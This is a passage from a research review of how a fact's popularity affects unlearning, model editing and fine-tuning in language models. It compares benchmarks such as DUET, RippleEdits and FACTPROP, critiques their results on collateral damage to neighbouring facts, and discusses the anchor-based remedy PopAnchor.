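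In the released model, unlearning popular facts appeared to backfire, since scores on the popular targets rose while retention hardly changed. Borisiuk and colleagues suggest that the unlearning acted as extra training on familiar facts. This is doubtful because judged accuracy on the same targets fell from 0.92 to 0.79 with NPO. The answers may have moved closer to the wording of the reference answers while becoming less accurate. Still, accuracy fell only about half as much as it did on obscure targets, which suggests that popular facts were harder to remove.

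Results on the released Gemma model don't support the curse of popularity either. Gradient ascent lowered its ROUGE-L score by 0.67 on popular targets and 0.25 on obscure ones. The score on retained facts fell by 0.34 when the targets were popular and 0.30 when they were obscure, so the model forgot far more of the popular facts with little extra loss of retained ones.

The best evidence for the curse therefore comes from facts about one topic, in a model that had just been trained on all of them. People who ask a company to delete a fact usually mean one that the model learned in its original training. For such facts, DUET gives little reason to think that popularity increases the damage.

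Shared answers may explain part of the result for cities. DUET's popular facts include some with a little-known subject and a famous object, such as (Cayenne, country, France). If many retained facts about cities also have France as their answer, training the model not to say "France" could damage them directly. DUET does not test this, but UNLamb compares retained facts that share an answer with a target to other retained facts. Those that shared an answer did worse than the others after gradient ascent on obscure targets, but better after it was applied to popular targets.

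### What remains after unlearning

In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) looked for knowledge that direct questions miss. Their test describes a person without naming them, then asks which of several other facts is true of that person. They ranked people by a combination of page views, number of references and Wikipedia article length, and compared the top tenth with the bottom tenth. They tested Qwen3-8B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

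"The curse of popularity" used NPO, with an added term to protect other knowledge, to make a model unlearn facts about people in technology, tennis and acting. The model still wrote the supposedly forgotten name in its reasoning in 74 to 92 percent of cases for popular people, but never for obscure people. Yet it chose the right fact 60 to 90 percent of the time for obscure people, compared with 37 to 79 percent for popular ones.

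Popularity thus changed the form of the information that survived unlearning, but obscure people were not clearly better protected. Maharjan and Liu consider what survived about obscure people the greater privacy risk, because a filter that looks for names would not catch it. The comparison may rest on very few people, though, since the figures for popular people in technology are identical to those for Elon Musk alone.

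### Adjusting the method to the facts

Even if deleting popular facts does no more damage than deleting obscure ones when the same amount is forgotten, a developer may need different settings for each. In UNLamb's test of gradient difference, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.4 increased the final score for obscure targets only from 0.71 to 0.80. The same change increased the score for popular targets from 0.23, with heavy damage, to 0.92, with almost nothing forgotten. Borisiuk and colleagues therefore recommend tuning the method separately for popular and obscure facts.

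A gentler method can avoid the damage, but it produces weaker forgetting. Borisiuk and colleagues tested UNDIAL, which trains a model on an adjusted version of its own output, on DUET. At the learning rate used in the main experiment, the fine-tuned model's score fell to 0.648 on obscure targets but only to 0.865 on popular ones. Retained facts showed no visible damage for either group, with scores of 0.987 or above.

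*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that collateral damage is local. As another remedy, it proposes a method that prioritises, during training, the retained facts most likely to be damaged. This could protect the neighbours of a popular fact without requiring a measure of its popularity.

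## Editing and fine-tuning experiments on connected facts

The closest real-world counterpart to the 2024 experiment is to change one fact in a model trained on ordinary text and then test connected facts. Researchers working on model editing did this first, mainly to learn whether changing a fact also changes the facts that follow from it.

### Edits to popular subjects

If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, the model should also name that brother's mother correctly. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2024) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests for such consequences. It includes 1,000 false edits about popular subjects, whose Wikipedia articles were among the 1,000 most viewed in at least one month. Another 1,000 are about mostly obscure subjects drawn at random from the Wikidata database. Cohen and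 colleagues scored only successful edits, and only on questions the model had answered correctly beforehand.

The two most relevant of their six tests are logical generalization, which covers facts that follow from the edit, and relation specificity, which covers other facts about the same subject that the edit should not change. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after edits with ROME.

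| Model | Logical generalization, random | Logical generalization, popular | Relation specificity, random | Relation specificity, popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 53.6 | 5.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| GPT-J | 53.8 | 5.5 | 39.4 | 22.3 |
| LLaMA 7B | 54.3 | 22.0 | 38.9 | 20.6 |
| GPT-NeoX | 61.6 | 36.4 | 50.7 | 50.8 |

Logical generalization is much worse for popular subjects in all four models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that more facts depend on each edit when the subject is popular. A low score on this test is not collateral damage, because a model that keeps its old answers also fails.

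Relation specificity measures damage only to facts about the edited subject. It allows a comparison that the artificial graphs did not, between the shares of same-subject facts that survive editing for popular and obscure subjects. In three of the four models, the share was only about half as large for popular subjects. The questions about popular subjects were not simply harder. When Cohen and colleagues put the new fact in LLaMA's prompt instead of changing its weights, the model answered 78.0 percent of these questions correctly, compared with 69.6 percent for random subjects.

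This is some evidence that popularity makes ROME more likely to damage each fact about a subject, in addition to giving the subject more facts to lose. However, the two groups contain different mixes of relations, which could explain part of the gap. RippleEdits also doesn't test unrelated facts, such as whether editing France's capital changes the model's answer about the population of Poland.

Newer editing methods protect the subject's other facts better. *SUIT* (2025) compares three methods on 100 popular edits from RippleEdits. Relation specificity was 22 percent for MEMIT, an extension of ROME, but 50 percent for SUIT and 60 percent for AlphaEdit. Logical generalization was between 19 and 26 percent for all three.

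Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) tested whether edits to popular facts hold when a user rewords the question, in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*. They measured popularity by the subject's monthly page views, its number of links in Wikidata, and co-occurrence, defined as the number of two-step paths between subject and object. Edits to popular facts worked almost as well as other edits on the original wording. On reworded questions, ROME's success rate for the most popular facts was about 14 points below its average when popularity was measured by page views, 21 by links and 9 by co-occurrence. The gaps for MEMIT were 11, 13 and 7 points.

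These gaps concern resistance to removal. The old answer often came back when the prompt included other information about the subject, so Ma and colleagues conclude that editing suppresses old answers without erasing them. Like most of RippleEdits, their test measures whether an edit succeeds, not how it affects unrelated facts.

### One false fact and its neighbours

Zhang and colleagues looked at facts further from the edited one. Their graph, FACTPROP, contains 100,015 entities and 432,562 facts, with 39 kinds of relation. They started from facts such as (Minecraft, developer, Mojang Studios), had a language model propose connected facts, and checked each proposal against Wikidata. They kept only questions with one main answer, so that a changed answer would usually be wrong. According to the *FACTPROP* dataset page, 75,357 of the links are inverses, which the popularity scores leave out.

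Each update taught a model one false fact, such as that the capital of France is Lyon. The training set had 150 questions about the false fact in different wordings, 400 about distant facts, and 100 from other domains. The last two groups were included to limit side effects. Zhang and colleagues trained LoRA matrices on these 650 questions in three Qwen models (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) and in Gemma 4 (31 billion).

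They then tested up to 30 other facts at each distance from one to five links. The flip rate at distance d is

flip rate = F / C

where C is the number of tested facts that the model answered correctly before the update and F is the number of those it answered wrongly afterwards. The question was worded identically both times.

Across about 139,000 such tests, the flip rate was 38 percent for the smallest Qwen model, 52 percent for the 9-billion-parameter model, 34 percent for the 27-billion-parameter model and 21 percent for Gemma. These are large losses for one false fact. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught a smaller Qwen model 8,000 new facts, and its accuracy on facts it already knew fell by only about 15 points.

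Damage on this scale may have little to do with the links between facts. In a graph where one entity is the answer to some 17,000 questions, five links probably connect almost any two facts. Zhang and colleagues tested each updated model on 50 unrelated questions to check for a general collapse, but they do not report the scores. In another test, they taught the 9-billion-parameter model 100 false facts at once, and 90 percent of its answers flipped on questions that shared no entity with the updates. That batch was far larger than a single update, but the result shows that this kind of training can destroy answers that have no direct connection to the updated facts.

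### Popular facts as bystanders and as sources

The experiment has two findings about popularity, and only the second resembles the claim from 2024.

When Zhang and colleagues updated a fact, neighbouring facts with popular objects flipped more often than those with rare ones in all four models. This held whether the updated fact was popular or rare. They also describe popular facts as easier to change directly, but their evidence for this is again flips among neighbouring facts. Ma and colleagues' results point the other way, since edits to popular facts held less well.

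The second finding is that updates to popular facts spread more errors than updates to rare ones. This pattern was clear in the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model but irregular in the other three models. Other results in the paper show the opposite pattern, even for the 9-billion-parameter model. With ten updates of each kind and no protective measures, the average flip rate was 80.5 percent after popular updates and 85.1 percent after rare ones. Rare updates did more damage at every distance except two links, where the rates were almost equal. Ten updates of each kind are too few to show which does more damage, but the evidence for this finding is much weaker than for the first.

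The first finding might also explain the second. Facts one link away from (Valbrune, country, France) include many others with France as their answer. These bystanders are popular, and popular bystanders flip more often whatever the source. A fair comparison of sources would therefore need their neighbours to be equally popular.

Even a firm result would not replicate the 2024 experiment, which ranked facts by their subjects. In FACTPROP, changing Valbrune's country counts as a popular update, but there are no other facts about Valbrune to lose, so the simplest explanation of the 2024 correlations does not apply to this update.

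The popularity of the object may also be a proxy for the type of relation. Questions with very common answers tend to ask about countries or languages, and some relations may be more fragile than others. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the two.

### Spelling, overlap and attention

One possible cause of flips is confusion between similar names, such as Apple Inc. and Apple Corps. Zhang and colleagues compared the spelling of the updated entity with that of each tested entity. Flips were more common when the names were very similar (64 percent, against about 35 percent for dissimilar names), but these cases made up less than 1 percent of the pairs. About 90 percent of the pairs had low similarity. The correlation between similarity and flipping was 0.05 overall and practically zero among facts at the same distance from the same update.

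This rules out spelling as the main cause but not similarity in the model's internal representations, where "Paris" and "Lyon" may be close although they share no letters. Kaplan and colleagues tested internal similarity by teaching a model the countries of 10,000 invented places. Some names, such as "Bergadena", resembled real ones, and others were partly or wholly random identifiers. The model forgot more about real places when the invented names were closer to real cities in its representations before training. Losses were 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points across four levels of increasing similarity.

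They explain this with a simplified model of memory, in which

probability of forgetting ≈ g(m / (η√(S/d)))

and g is a decreasing function. Here m is the margin by which the stored answer beats its nearest rival, η is the learning rate, S is the summed squared overlap between the new subjects and the stored one, and d is the number of dimensions in the representation. Popularity could work in both directions. A popular fact probably has a larger margin, which protects it, but its subject may overlap with more of the things a developer updates. Nothing in the formula depends directly on how many facts share an answer, so it does not predict the FACTPROP result without further assumptions.

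Zhang and colleagues propose that models retrieve popular facts through the same routes as many other facts, so updating one disturbs the others. As evidence, they measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier word as it produces an answer. They calculated how much an update changed the attention on the entity's name in a neighbouring question, adjusting for the name's length.

| Model | Change after popular updates | Change after rare updates |
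|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 2 billion | 0.956 | 0.851 |
| Qwen, 9 billion | 0.421 | 0.187 |
| Gemma, 31 billion | 0.139 | 0.102 |

One link away, popular updates changed attention more than rare ones in all three models tested. At greater distances the order varied, and in the smallest model rare updates changed attention more at two links (0.754 against 0.476).

The change in attention is correlated with the damage but has not been shown to cause it. The LoRA matrices act on two of the components that produce attention and its output, so an update could alter attention and spoil answers separately. The two also do not rise together across models, since the smallest Qwen model had more than twice the attention change of the 9-billion-parameter model but a lower flip rate. Showing causation would require restoring the original attention pattern in an updated model and checking whether the correct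 answers return.

The original answers may also be recoverable. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on invented biographies and then on new ones whose answers all came from one part of the vocabulary. Recall of some old facts collapsed, then partly recovered as training on the new facts continued, although the old ones never reappeared in the training data. The new training had pushed all the old representations in the same direction, which hid the facts without erasing them. The FACTPROP updates repeat one false answer 150 times and could have a similar effect, so a flip to a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model has lost the fact.

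### Why rare facts can be weaker and still flip less

The first FACTPROP finding seems to conflict with the well-known pattern that rare facts are harder for models to learn. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) showed that a model's ability to answer a question depends on how many relevant documents were in its training data.

The two results are compatible because the flip rate counts only facts the model knew before the update. Suppose a model knows 80 of 100 popular facts and 20 of 100 rare ones, and an update flips 40 percent of the known popular facts and 30 percent of the known rare ones. The model then knows 48 popular facts and 14 rare ones, so it still knows far more popular facts despite their higher flip rate. The few rare facts it knew may also be unusually hard to flip, for instance because the answer is easy to guess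 from a village's French name.

The evidence that rare facts are harder to keep is less consistent. Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, taught models sets of unfamiliar facts until they answered every question correctly, then trained them on other facts. On average, the models retained only 13.5 percent of random letter-and-number pairs, but they retained more facts about obscure entities (47.0 percent) than general trivia (39.8 percent). All of these facts were newly learned, whereas FACTPROP tests facts from the original training.

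A different kind of change can reverse the FACTPROP pattern even among older facts. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) describes an edit that removes the directions in a model's weights that its predictions are least sensitive to on average. Accuracy changed by only a few points on frequent relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78 percent of its original level on the rarest, such as a company's chief executive. Unlike a FACTPROP update, this edit taught the model nothing new. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that training may damage popular facts because those facts directly interfere with the new answer, while rare facts fade because nothing in the training maintains them.

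The wording of the training examples also affects how many earlier facts a model keeps. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models kept 8 to 9 percent of earlier facts when later facts were taught as repeated statements, and 44 to 48 percent when they were taught through varied examples. FACTPROP used varied wording throughout and a single set of training settings, so its flip rates may not hold for other ways of updating a model.

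### Protecting popular facts

Zhang and colleagues used their first finding to design a remedy, PopAnchor. An anchor is a question on which the updated model must keep behaving like the original. The training loss is

total loss = update loss + λ × sum over anchors of KL(original ‖ updated)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models give the same probability to every possible answer and grows as their probabilities differ more. λ is 0.1. PopAnchor picks anchors that have answers with high in-degree and come from parts of the graph with no path to the facts being tested.

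The table compares flip rates, in percent, for different choices of 100 anchors. In the first row, each update changes one fact. The other rows use batches of 100 false facts from the public benchmarks CounterFact and MQuAKE, and their test facts share no entity with the updates or the anchors. "Similar" anchors are questions close in meaning to the updates.

| Test | None | Random | Rare | Similar | Popular |
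|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTPROP, Qwen 9B | 79.8 | 74.7 | 71.6 | not tested | 68.0 |
| CounterFact, Qwen 9B | 89.9 | 76.4 | 86.3 | 79.6 | 72.1 |
| CounterFact, Gemma 31B | 76.5 | 68.5 | 65.9 | 77.7 | 55.7 |
| MQuAKE, Qwen 9B | 89.7 | 48.3 | 69.8 | 50.7 | 41.4 |
| MQuAKE, Gemma 31B | 9.3 | 35.1 | 17.5 | 8.2 | 6.2 |

Popular anchors had the lowest flip rate in every row. But in FACTPROP, rare anchors also had a lower flip rate than random ones, which Zhang and colleagues drew from facts outside the hubs. If popularity alone made an anchor useful, rare anchors should have done worst.

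In the strangest result, random anchors raised Gemma's flip rate on MQuAKE from 9.3 to 35.1 percent, although the anchor term is meant to preserve the model's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues do not explain why. If the choice of anchors can increase the damage this much, the gap of less than 4 points between popular and rare anchors in FACTPROP may be due to chance.

PopAnchor also fails to prevent most of the damage in several tests. With popular anchors, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model still lost 68 percent of the FACTPROP facts it had known and 72 percent of those in the CounterFact test. A similar penalty can work well without any measure of popularity. Kaplan and colleagues kept their model close to an earlier copy of itself on the training questions, which cut the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2. Their updates did much less harm even without the penalty, so the two remedies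 still need to be tested on the same task.

Zhang and colleagues warn that prioritising popular facts could favour well-represented entities and leave rare knowledge less protected. They report PopAnchor's results separately for popular and rare updates, but not for popular and rare bystander facts. A lower average flip rate could therefore hide greater losses among rare facts.
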